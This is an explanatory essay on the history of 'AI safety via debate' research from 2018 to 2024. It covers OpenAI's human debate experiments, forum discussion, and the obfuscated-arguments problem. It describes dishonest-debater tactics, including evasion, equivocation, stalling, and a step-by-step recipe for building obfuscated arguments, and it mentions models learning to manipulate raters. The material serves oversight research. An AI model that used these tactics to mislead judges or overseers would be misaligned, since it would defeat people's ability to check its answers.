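# Why work on AI safety via debate went quiet around 2020–2022

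## How AI safety via debate was meant to work

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a judge decides which wins, and the systems learn from the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Their group stopped working on debate around the end of 2020, and researchers published little under that name until about 2022. Explanations for this lull depend on details of the original design, especially how strong it needed the debaters to be, and on how few people backed it.

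### The oversight problem

To train a model, someone or something has to score its work. For easy tasks, a person can show the model what to do, for example by labelling images. For harder tasks, people may still be able to recognise success. Few people could steer an oddly jointed simulated robot through a backflip, but most can see whether it landed one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, relies on this ability.

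Ratings stop helping once the work is too long or too technical for a person to rate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy grew, but that is far too slow for training. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies millions, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. Methods for supervising AI systems on tasks like these, usually with AI systems helping the human supervisor, are called scalable oversight. Without them, developers tend to fall back on whatever they can measure. For example,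 a model that pursues user-reported satisfaction hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings (Christiano et al., 2018).

A natural remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the person may be unable to judge that criticism either, and then somebody has to look for flaws in the criticism. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that stacking explainers on explainers had long struck him as "ridiculous epicycles". He changed his mind because of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had just shown how well machine learning could do at contests with one winner and one loser. The whole stack becomes such a contest if each layer's job is to find flaws in the layer before it.

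### The game

The simplest version has two debaters, whom Irving and colleagues call Alice and Bob, and runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

The judge's instructions are in ordinary language, something like "the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing". In slides for the talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) imagined debates of 20 to 100 sentences.

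Training works by self-play. The same network plays both sides, which keeps them roughly equal in strength, and each improvement gives the network a harder opponent. To save human time, a second model learns to predict what a human judge would decide and does most of the judging. Irving and colleagues assumed that judging is easier than debating, so the judge model could be weaker than the debaters and need less data. Irving was less comfortable about this in the 2019 interview. He said that if the judge model had to reach human level before the debaters could train against it, developers would have to solve alignment for the judge first, and he considered the question unresolved.

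After training, the system can skip the debate and stop at step 2, where it states its answer, because a debater that expects an attack should open with the answer most likely to survive one. All of this depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Where that holds, honesty should be the winning strategy, and two well-trained debaters might well open with the same true answer, which the rules allow. The paper says that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

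### Why one line of argument might be enough

The paper's everyday example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would probably side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks.

A full comparison of the two destinations would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and much else, with objections to each point and replies to each objection. This tree of possible arguments is far too big to show anybody, so the judge sees only one path through it. The judge can still learn about the rest of the tree from that path, because the debaters chose each step in order to win. If Alice knew of a worse problem with Bali than the passport, she would have raised it, so if she can't answer Bob's point about expedited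 service, the judge can infer that her other objections were no better. For the same reason, Alice isn't allowed to change the subject. If she drops the passport and proposes Hawaii instead, she loses, since Bali was still a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and one game is decent evidence about who plays better.

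How much the judge can learn from a single path depends on how well both sides play. In the comments on the forum post *AI Safety via Debate*, the researcher Wei Dai observed that a competent Alice would never have mentioned the passport, because she would know how easily Bob could answer. Irving agreed that the example was too simple and said that he also lacked a satisfying picture of near-optimal debates.

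Wei Dai also objected that some true answers rest on many weak considerations instead of one strong one. This objection seems to me harder to dismiss than the first. The paper's remedy is to make debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence. But any debater with finite time will be overconfident somewhere. Bob can study half of Alice's points twice as closely as she did and attack whichever turns out worst.

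### The complexity result and its assumption

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Complexity theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible to run.

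On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer together with evidence, the judge can check questions in NP, much as a person can check a completed sudoku that they couldn't have solved. Now let a second system reply. Writing *q* for the question, *x* for Alice's statement, *y* for Bob's and *H* for the judge, Alice wins when

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

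In words, she has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets debate settle a larger class of questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate under optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

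"AI safety via debate" illustrates the mechanism with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. Her total is wrong, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong, and Bob names a half where the figure is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore expose the false total with only some addition and one primality test.

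Bob's task is much harder. In every round he has to know which half contains the error, and the proof assumes that he does, since it allows the debaters "arbitrary computational power" and limits only the judge. That assumption is harmless for a range up to one million. But for numbers hundreds of digits long, no computer could do the counting, and an honest Bob might be sure that Alice's total was wrong without being able to say where. Human debate experiments at OpenAI later ran into a problem of this kind, called obfuscated arguments, in which a long argument for a false answer contains a flaw that neither debater can locate.

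"AI safety via debate" calls its complexity results "analogies only" and says that practical systems are not expected to reach all of PSPACE. In his 2019 slides, Irving considered debaters weaker than the theorem assumes. In his example, Alice says that there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob would have found one. Bob says that he can't find one but that they may still exist. By the logic of the proof Alice wins, which is reasonable only if Bob is all-powerful. Irving listed several partial fixes, none of which satisfied him, and noted that making the debaters equally strong through self-play did not seem to be enough.

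Brown-Cohen and colleagues later pointed out that assuming debaters have unlimited computing power leaves open whether actual models could carry out the protocols efficiently, and whether limits on computing power might favour the liar. Their 2023 protocols let an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. However, the protocols only apply to questions where the debaters can write out reasoning that people could, with enough patience, check step by step.

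The theorem also assumes a judge who is slow but never makes a mistake. People make mistakes, and they tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe. In the slides, Irving suggested that there is a threshold of judging ability below which debate achieves nothing or ends in disaster, and above which it could align systems much stronger than the judge. He thought humans were probably close to that threshold, and called all of this mostly an educated guess.

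### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper reports one machine-learning experiment, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to guess a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, who saw nothing else. The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search rather than with trained networks of their own. This method simulates many possible continuations of a game, here 10,000 for each move, and the debaters could consult the judge's network during the search.

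"AI safety via debate" reports results for two versions of the game. In one, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. In the other, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The percentages below give the judge's accuracy, averaged over which side moved first.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
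| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies, which makes the last column more comparable to the first than it might seem, even though the judge there picks between two digits instead of ten. Commitment made a large difference because a liar who can change its claim partway through forces the honest debater to guard against every lie at once. Moving second also helped. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second.

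So a weak judge can do better with two opposed advisers than with random evidence, even when one adviser is trying to mislead it. That is encouraging, but it is very little evidence about debates in language. A debater can choose misleading pixels, but every pixel it reveals is real, whereas a sentence can be false, or vague enough for the speaker to reinterpret later. The judge in the image game also has no chain of reasoning to follow, and the debaters' advantage is that they see more of the image, whereas the proposal is meant for systems that think better than the judge. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, Amodei and Irving wrote that they used images because language models were not yet capable enough. They had tried debates in words only in informal games, where people played the debaters and argued over whether a photograph hidden from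 the judge showed a cat or a dog.

### Amplification and the group behind both ideas

Debate grew out of amplification, an earlier idea of Christiano's. Suppose a person has to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. They put narrower questions about parts of the document to several copies of an AI model and combine the replies. The model then learns to imitate the combined answer, which gives the person better assistants for the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested this only on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. Both methods deal with a tree of questions too big for anybody to inspect, and under similar idealisations both can solve any problem in PSPACE, amplification by recursion and debate by playing a game. In amplification the human picks the subquestions and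 independent copies of the model answer them, while in debate both jobs fall to debaters with positions to defend. Irving saw this as an advantage of debate. People assessing a job applicant may never think to ask whether the applicant's name is swaying them, but a debater who could win by raising the matter has a reason to do so. Amplification has the advantage that it can train by imitation alone, which keeps the model closer to what people do.

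The same few people worked on debate and amplification. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both 2018 papers, and the forum post that announced the debate paper introduced its three authors as "the OpenAI safety team". Irving's slides from April 2019 divided safety work at OpenAI into four subteams. Debate and amplification belonged to the Reflection subteam, which worked on learning what people want by asking them questions. *Writeup*, an account by Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate research from the second half of 2019, credits the work to a "Reflection-Humans" team and names four main researchers: Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving.

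## What stopped and what continued between 2020 and 2022

Published work on debate was sparse for about fourteen months, from mid-February 2021 to April 2022. This decline started later and was shorter than "2020 to 2022" suggests. Forum users wrote more about debate in 2020 than in any other year up to 2024. The decline began soon after OpenAI published the last results from its experiments with human debaters.

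### Posts by year

Much of the public discussion of debate took place on LessWrong, a forum with a large AI safety readership, and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Users of both sites label posts by topic. As of spring 2026, LessWrong's topic page for debate, *Debate (AI safety technique)*, listed 113 posts, 68 of them from 2018 to 2024. The middle column below shows how many of those 68 were posted each year. The last column includes only those with a form of the word "debate" in the title, excluding a 2023 announcement of a website feature called "Debates".

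| Year | All tagged posts | "Debate" in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 3 |
| 2019 | 5 | 4 |
| 2020 | 17 | 12 |
| 2021 | 7 | 3 |
| 2022 | 15 | 6 |
| 2023 | 9 | 5 |
| 2024 | 12 | 6 |

The yearly totals do not show how closely the posts were clustered. Thirteen of the 17 posts from 2020 date from July or later, and another five followed by 12 February 2021. After that, the page has only two posts until 11 April 2022, the date of the first of that year's 15 posts. The two are a podcast interview by Filan (2021) with Barnes, who mentioned that she no longer worked on debate, and a general survey of AI alignment by the researcher Neel Nanda.

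Users apply the label by hand, sometimes loosely. The 2024 total includes a post titled "OpenAI Credit Account (2510$)". Two other posts from 2024 appear in a tagging log on the Alignment Forum's *Debate (AI safety technique)* page but had dropped off the list by 2026, including one about GPT-3.5 judging debates between copies of GPT-4o. The figures cover both sites that share the label, because the list doesn't separate them. Errors of this size could change the ranking of 2020 and 2022, but they could hardly produce the drop from twelve debate titles to three.

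The bigger problem is work that never reached the forums. Academics may publish papers that nobody posts there, and researchers may do relevant work without calling it debate. Laboratories also keep some work to themselves. In July 2022 Irving, by then at DeepMind, told Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that his team had built "bits and pieces" of long, multi-round debates but had not shared them. So activity may have fallen less than publication did, though nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

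### Four strands of work

Research on debate came from four fairly separate efforts, which stopped and started at different times.

OpenAI's human experiments were the most sustained of these before the lull. In May 2018 Irving and colleagues released a web page where people could try debating. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving and Amanda Askell published in 2019, argued that research on the human side of alignment shouldn't have to wait for better machine learning, because people could play the AI systems in experiments. Interface designers already used the similar "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the machine, but in debate experiments the judges would know that the debaters were people. Barnes and colleagues published the first substantial write-up of the experiments in February 2020. In August Barnes advertised for outsiders to test the team's debate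 rules by trying to break them, and in December the team reported the obfuscated arguments problem.

The forum writing was conceptual, and much of it came from people outside OpenAI. It included new versions of debate, comparisons with other proposals, and objections.

At DeepMind, Irving co-wrote three papers that he described to Filan as pieces of a larger plan that included debate. The connection is clearest for GopherCite, a language model trained to support its answers with quotations from sources. If judges can only check things that everybody knows, few interesting debates will end in a claim they can settle. Reliable quotations give debaters many more facts that judges can check. In a second paper, one language model wrote around a million questions that might provoke bad answers from another, and a classifier flagged the failures. Irving saw this as related to debate too, because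 he thought of debate in its most general sense as models criticising themselves. The third paper was about how uncertain a model should be when it predicts the quality of an answer.

None of the three had two debaters arguing to win a judge's verdict, and none was labeled as debate. They count as continued work on debate only if one accepts Irving's account of what they were leading to. His account is plausible because DeepMind later published work explicitly on debate, starting with the theoretical paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in November 2023.

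Academic experiments had barely begun before the lull. In July 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík posted about how to train an image classifier with debate. That autumn, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled debate mathematically. It also noted that the best Go programs already learned through a process that could be interpreted as debate, and took this as some evidence that debate could compete with other problem-solving methods. The next academic experiment on the list is from April 2022, when Sam Bowman of New York University posted *A Small Negative Result on Debate*. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described his programme as a fork of older ideas and credited the 2018 paper and later work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and others.

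The table gives the items on either side of the gap. For the forums it uses only conceptual posts mainly about debate.

| Strand | Last item before the gap | First item after it |
|---|---|---|
| Human experiments at OpenAI | Report on obfuscated arguments, 23 December 2020 | None by the end of 2024 |
| Conceptual writing on forums | *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, 27 January 2021 | *The limits of AI safety via debate*, 10 May 2022 |
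| Preparatory work at DeepMind | None | Interview about the three papers, 1 July 2022 |
| Academic experiments | Kovařík's image classifier, 23 July 2019 | *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, 12 April 2022 |

Only the first strand was clearly a running project that ended. The academic gap began more than a year before OpenAI's experiments ended, so the end of those experiments can't explain the start of the gap. OpenAI's closest follow-up on the list was a June 2022 post about using AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws, a setup with a critic but no opposing debater.

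When research on debate picked up again, most of it came from other organizations. Within twelve days in November 2023, a New York University group released a paper on debates between human experts, DeepMind released its theoretical paper, and Anthropic researchers posted a progress update. More experimental work followed in February, May and July 2024.

### The forum discussion of 2020 and early 2021

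The February 2020 write-up gave forum writers concrete ideas to develop. One was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what happened later, so a liar has trouble keeping its story consistent. In May, Evan Hubinger built on this in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In his variant, the debaters can also inspect each other's internal workings, including those of earlier copies, and a debater can win by showing the judge evidence that its opponent is deceptive. Five more posts followed in July, on topics such as how to judge a debate and what debate has in common with the law of evidence.

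Discussion continued after the report on obfuscated arguments, with six more posts within eight weeks. In the most enthusiastic one, *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called debate "probably the most exciting existing safety research direction". He had been much less impressed when he first read about it.

Part of his case was practical. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, clearly contained a great deal of knowledge, but getting specific answers out of it was hard. Training on human ratings might help, but rating answers to complex questions would take people too much time. Debate would save time by letting them judge something simpler than whether a whole answer is good. He also thought that systems that only answer questions could be very useful because they could do safety research.

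Ngo had also once doubted debate because arguments between people so often fail to reach the truth. The comparison with Go changed his mind. An onlooker can learn a lot from one game of Go only because the players are strong, and human debaters aren't good enough for one exchange to be as informative. He suggested imagining a debate in which each side consults a large team of experts before every statement, so that an error is probably a deliberate lie and the side that makes it deserves to lose. An honest debater would still sometimes lose through a small slip, but AI systems can repeat a debate many times.

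Ngo replied that the physics questions in OpenAI's experiments were chosen to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics. He thought debaters might do better if they knew the field thoroughly or could test predictions instead of only arguing. He also thought the OpenAI team was asking too much in trying to get at everything a model knows, since getting at part of it might be enough to prevent a catastrophe. These are reasonable doubts about how far the results generalise, but Ngo had no new experiments to support them. He was also unsure whether debate could remove unsafe goals that a model had already acquired in earlier training.

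The objections in the comments on Ngo's post were mostly about the judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined an AI system that produces sentences for a person to rate from 1 to 100. He argued that people can tell good arguments from bad ones only up to a point, because human brains evolved to resist persuasion by other humans. He expected that a system searching much harder for highly rated sentences would eventually find ones that exploit the rater.

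He illustrated this with some statistics. Let *V* be the true value of a sentence, *D* the error in the rating, and *U* = *V* + *D* the rating itself. If *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true value of a sentence with rating *u* is

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*))

If *V* has a variance of 1 and *D* has a variance of 10, a sentence rated 11 has an expected true value of only 1, and the other 10 points are error. The sentence is still better than average. The problem is worse when ratings are less reliable for some kinds of sentences than for others, because a search for high ratings then tends to select the kinds that people judge least reliably.

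Ngo agreed with all of this and counted it in debate's favour. He hoped that debate would raise the complexity of the arguments people can reliably evaluate, and would fail only after it had helped researchers find something better, but he had no strong view on whether this hope was justified. Another commenter, William_S, suggested splitting arguments into single steps and evaluating each one separately, as in a mathematical proof, where harder theorems don't need harder steps. This would make the judge harder to manipulate, but it is subject to the obfuscated arguments problem.

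The commenter Charlie Steiner objected to the Go analogy. Go programs only have to search, because everybody knows the rules and how to score the board, whereas people's ability to recognise a good moral argument is in doubt. If developers first have to repair that ability, he argued, the repair alone achieves alignment and debate just searches for whatever people approve of. Another commenter proposed limiting debate to mathematics and physics. Steiner conceded this was more objective but thought some dishonest style of argument might still win.

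I think Steiner's objection is the stronger of the two against debate in particular. Yudkowsky's applies to any training on human approval, and in debate an opponent at least has a reason to expose the trick. But both were about how debate might fail with very capable systems, and neither was an obvious reason for a researcher in 2021 to stop experimenting.

Interest therefore lasted only about two months longer than the experiments. The forum writers had drawn partly on OpenAI's results. Hubinger borrowed cross-examination from them, and Ngo answered them in two of his nine points. Once the results stopped, the writers may have run out of new material.

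### Amplification over the same years

Amplification is a useful comparison because it had the same few backers as debate. If both methods lost attention at the same time, the cause was probably something they shared. LessWrong's topic page for *Iterated Amplification* lists 61 posts from 2018 to 2024. Christiano wrote many of the early ones, and some later posts also carry the debate label, so the table shows the totals with each group removed.

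| Year | All amplification posts | Without Christiano's | Without those also tagged debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 13 | 21 |
| 2019 | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| 2020 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 2021 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2022 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Work on amplification was already declining when work on debate peaked. In 2020, only four posts concerned amplification but not debate, while 17 concerned debate. Part of the decline reflects Christiano's posting schedule, since he posted 16 of the 35 amplification items from 2018 and 2019 between November 2018 and February 2019.

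Debate and amplification were both quiet in 2021, which could have had a shared cause, such as the loss of people who worked on both. From 2022 to 2024, debate had 36 forum posts, while amplification had 11 and showed no sign of a revival. Papers on amplification might show a different pattern. Still, a cause that affected both methods equally would not explain why amplification faded first, or why only debate came back.

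## The human debate experiments and the obfuscated arguments problem

OpenAI's experiments in which people played the part of the AI debaters were the one strand of debate research that clearly ended. For more than a year, the team looked for ways a dishonest debater could win and changed the rules to block each one. The obfuscated argument, the last problem to come out of the experiments, still worked after all of these changes, and the team could not fix it.

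### Physics questions and lay judges

The experiments rested on a comparison with hiring an expert. Someone who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will get lazy or wrong answers. Barnes and colleagues expected the same problem if developers used lay ratings to train an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics. But if some set of debate rules rewarded human experts for being honest in front of lay judges, developers might train AI systems with the same rules.

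In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer to a physics problem while another defended a clearly worse answer. Both debaters understood the problem, but the judge, who had to pick the right answer, did not. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but confuse most readers. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same because the floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water and, since the air weighs almost nothing, melts into that same weight of water.

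The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, debaters reliably got right, and no single decisive argument could settle. It avoided formal mathematics, where it was fairly confident that debate would work. It also learned to avoid questions like one about slinkies, where videos showed what happens but neither debaters nor experimenters could easily explain why.

The first plan, in mid-2019, was a fairly conventional experiment. Debaters would exchange messages of up to 350 characters, and many workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or a wrong answer.

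The team gave this up partly because the workers rushed. Debates also kept failing after the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters, even when very smart and motivated people spent about an hour on one. The team also wanted more than a small statistical edge over a baseline. Its goal was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and for participants to feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage. So the researchers mostly debated among themselves, worked out what had gone wrong, changed the rules and tried again.

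This was a quick way to find problems, but Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what the team had done. The team published its rules, sample debates, diagrams of arguments and descriptions of failures, but no controlled success rate. Nobody outside the team can tell how close it came to 90%, or whether judges did better with a debate than with one explanation.

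More formal tests were on the way. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to try to beat trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. If the pilot revealed no flaw in the rules themselves, the team planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The team also learned to screen its judges, accepting only those who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected for attentive people who would still find the debate questions hard.

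### Evasion and structured debate

In the early debates, people could write whatever they liked, and dishonest debaters used this freedom to avoid questions. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then asked a new question to take control of the discussion. Other dishonest debaters kept repeating their most persuasive point.

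Debate works only if the honest side can keep the judge's attention on the flaw in the other side's argument. Barnes argued to Filan that reading more carefully would not have solved this problem for the judge. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which claim to look into.

So the team introduced rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously supported their answers with two to four short claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of each other's argument. A debater could accept or contest an objection. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and this repeated until the dispute was narrow. The judge decided only the last round, and its winner won the debate.

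Both sides had to build an argument as well as attack one, because the team had noticed that whoever framed the problem tended to gain an advantage. A dishonest debater could break a problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true but pointed to the wrong answer. The team later dealt with this by letting debaters use the next round to argue about which answer the claims in the previous round, taken together, really supported.

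### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Short claims created another problem, because 250 characters are rarely enough to be precise. In one iceberg debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the side of the tub.

"The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the air inside it. Once the air is gone, more of the ice is under water, so the ice alone displaces more water. But the air no longer takes up room below the surface, and the total displacement stays the same. The dishonest debater meant only the ice when the honest debater attacked the claim that displacement increases, but meant the ice and the air when the honest debater attacked the step from there to the water spilling over. Explaining this switch to a judge took more space than the rules allowed, and the judge couldn't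 just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too.

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but no such list could be long enough. The eventual solution, cross-examination, came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. The honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the claim, whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and has a reply to each possible answer:

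- If the copy says that it means only the ice, the honest debater points out that more displacement by the ice doesn't imply more displacement overall.
- If the copy says that it means the ice and the air, the honest debater points out that the air doesn't sink lower in the water, since it escapes.
- If the copy answers differently on different occasions, or refuses to answer, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction or the refusal.

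Human stand-ins can't copy themselves, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could return the debate to the point where the disputed term first came up and resume from there. This relied on some good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep going back indefinitely. In another, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

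Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they supported this with worked examples and did not compare debates with and without it. They also worried about using it in training. A dishonest debater would do best by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own earlier copy, even though the opponent and both copies are all the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move. They thought the game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might be unstable. Theorists still use cross-examination, for example in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which studies how little of a debate the judge has to read.

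### Stalling and payments

Someone also has to choose which disagreement the next round covers. If the rules pick a debater at random to choose, the dishonest one can keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching a claim the judge can settle. Barnes considered forced draws as worrying as dishonest wins, because debates that always end in draws are useless for training.

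The team's solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one debater is willing, that one chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the error is can give up points several times, because exposing the error wins back more than they lost. In the iceberg debate, for instance, it would be worth giving up points to pursue the claim about displacement. A dishonest debater who gave up points to question whether floating objects really displace their own weight of water would lose points at every step and never find a mistake.

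Probabilities needed a repair as well. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the claim turns out true, the higher figure looks better, so a judge who simply picks the better answer will side with the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The team replaced this with a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points under which debaters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, a debater who states probability *p* for this claim has an expected penalty of

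−0.98 ln *p* − 0.02 ln(1 − *p*)

The honest figure of 98% costs 0.098 on average and the exaggerated one costs 0.184.

Payments only work if the honest debater can find the error. In the iceberg debate, the error was a word used with two meanings, and a physicist could point to it. The team failed to fix the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when nobody can locate the error.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

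Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

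A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument just because it was easier to follow. But then the judge would be comparing two whole arguments, a task that debate was supposed to replace with checking one small claim.

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that dishonest debaters could often create arguments like this. An obfuscated argument, in their account, has these features:

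- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a random or otherwise simple search probably won't find them.
- Neither debater knows where they are.

The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. That reply doesn't show that an argument is dishonest, because an honest argument can also have many steps and fail if any one of them fails. The dishonest debater can then make the same claim about it, that there must be a mistake somewhere but it's hard to find.

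The honest debater could escape the problem by persuading the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there had been one, so that the opponent's failure to point to any would count in the honest argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore added the condition that the honest debater can't persuade the judge of this. The claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it's true, or they may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which is difficult to turn into an argument.

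In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says flaws are unlikely enough that the judge can trust it, and another who says they aren't. The only difference is that the steps the judge checks are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it's true.
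2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help to support your answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same again for the new claims.

After enough rounds, the dishonest debater either is defending a claim that happens to be true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false conclusion follows easily.

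A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim *F*. They pick some unrelated claim *A* that has an even chance of being true, and assert two things:

- *A*
- *A* ⇒ *F* (if *A*, then *F*)

In logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, only the first assertion is false. So exactly one is false, but anyone who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which.

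The debater can then hide the flaw further by splitting each assertion in two. To defend *A*, they pick another claim *B* with an even chance of being true, and assert:

- *B* ⇒ *A*
- (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

If *A* is true, both of these are true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *B*. Splitting *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way, with a third claim *C*, gives four assertions. One is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of assertions without adding another false one, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and only one of them is false.

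### What checking a few steps can tell the judge

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and a judge has time to check 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance (20 in 1,000) of finding the flaw. The other 98% of the time, every step checked is correct. If the judge started out thinking the argument equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, 20 correct steps would raise the probability that it's honest only to 1 / (1 + 0.98), or 50.5%. To have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

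Random checks work much better if the conclusion survives a few mistakes. If it fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, then 20 random checks have about an 88% chance of hitting a wrong step when it does fail. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument if it was small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believed many important decisions had no justification of either kind.

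Honest arguments in the physics debates were often neither small nor robust. In a partial diagram of one, the team had already drawn around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much. Even at 99% per step, 30 independent steps give a probability of

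0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

that all of them are correct. With 60 steps it falls to about 55%. Real steps are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how an honest debater can be right about everything and still leave a careful judge unsure.

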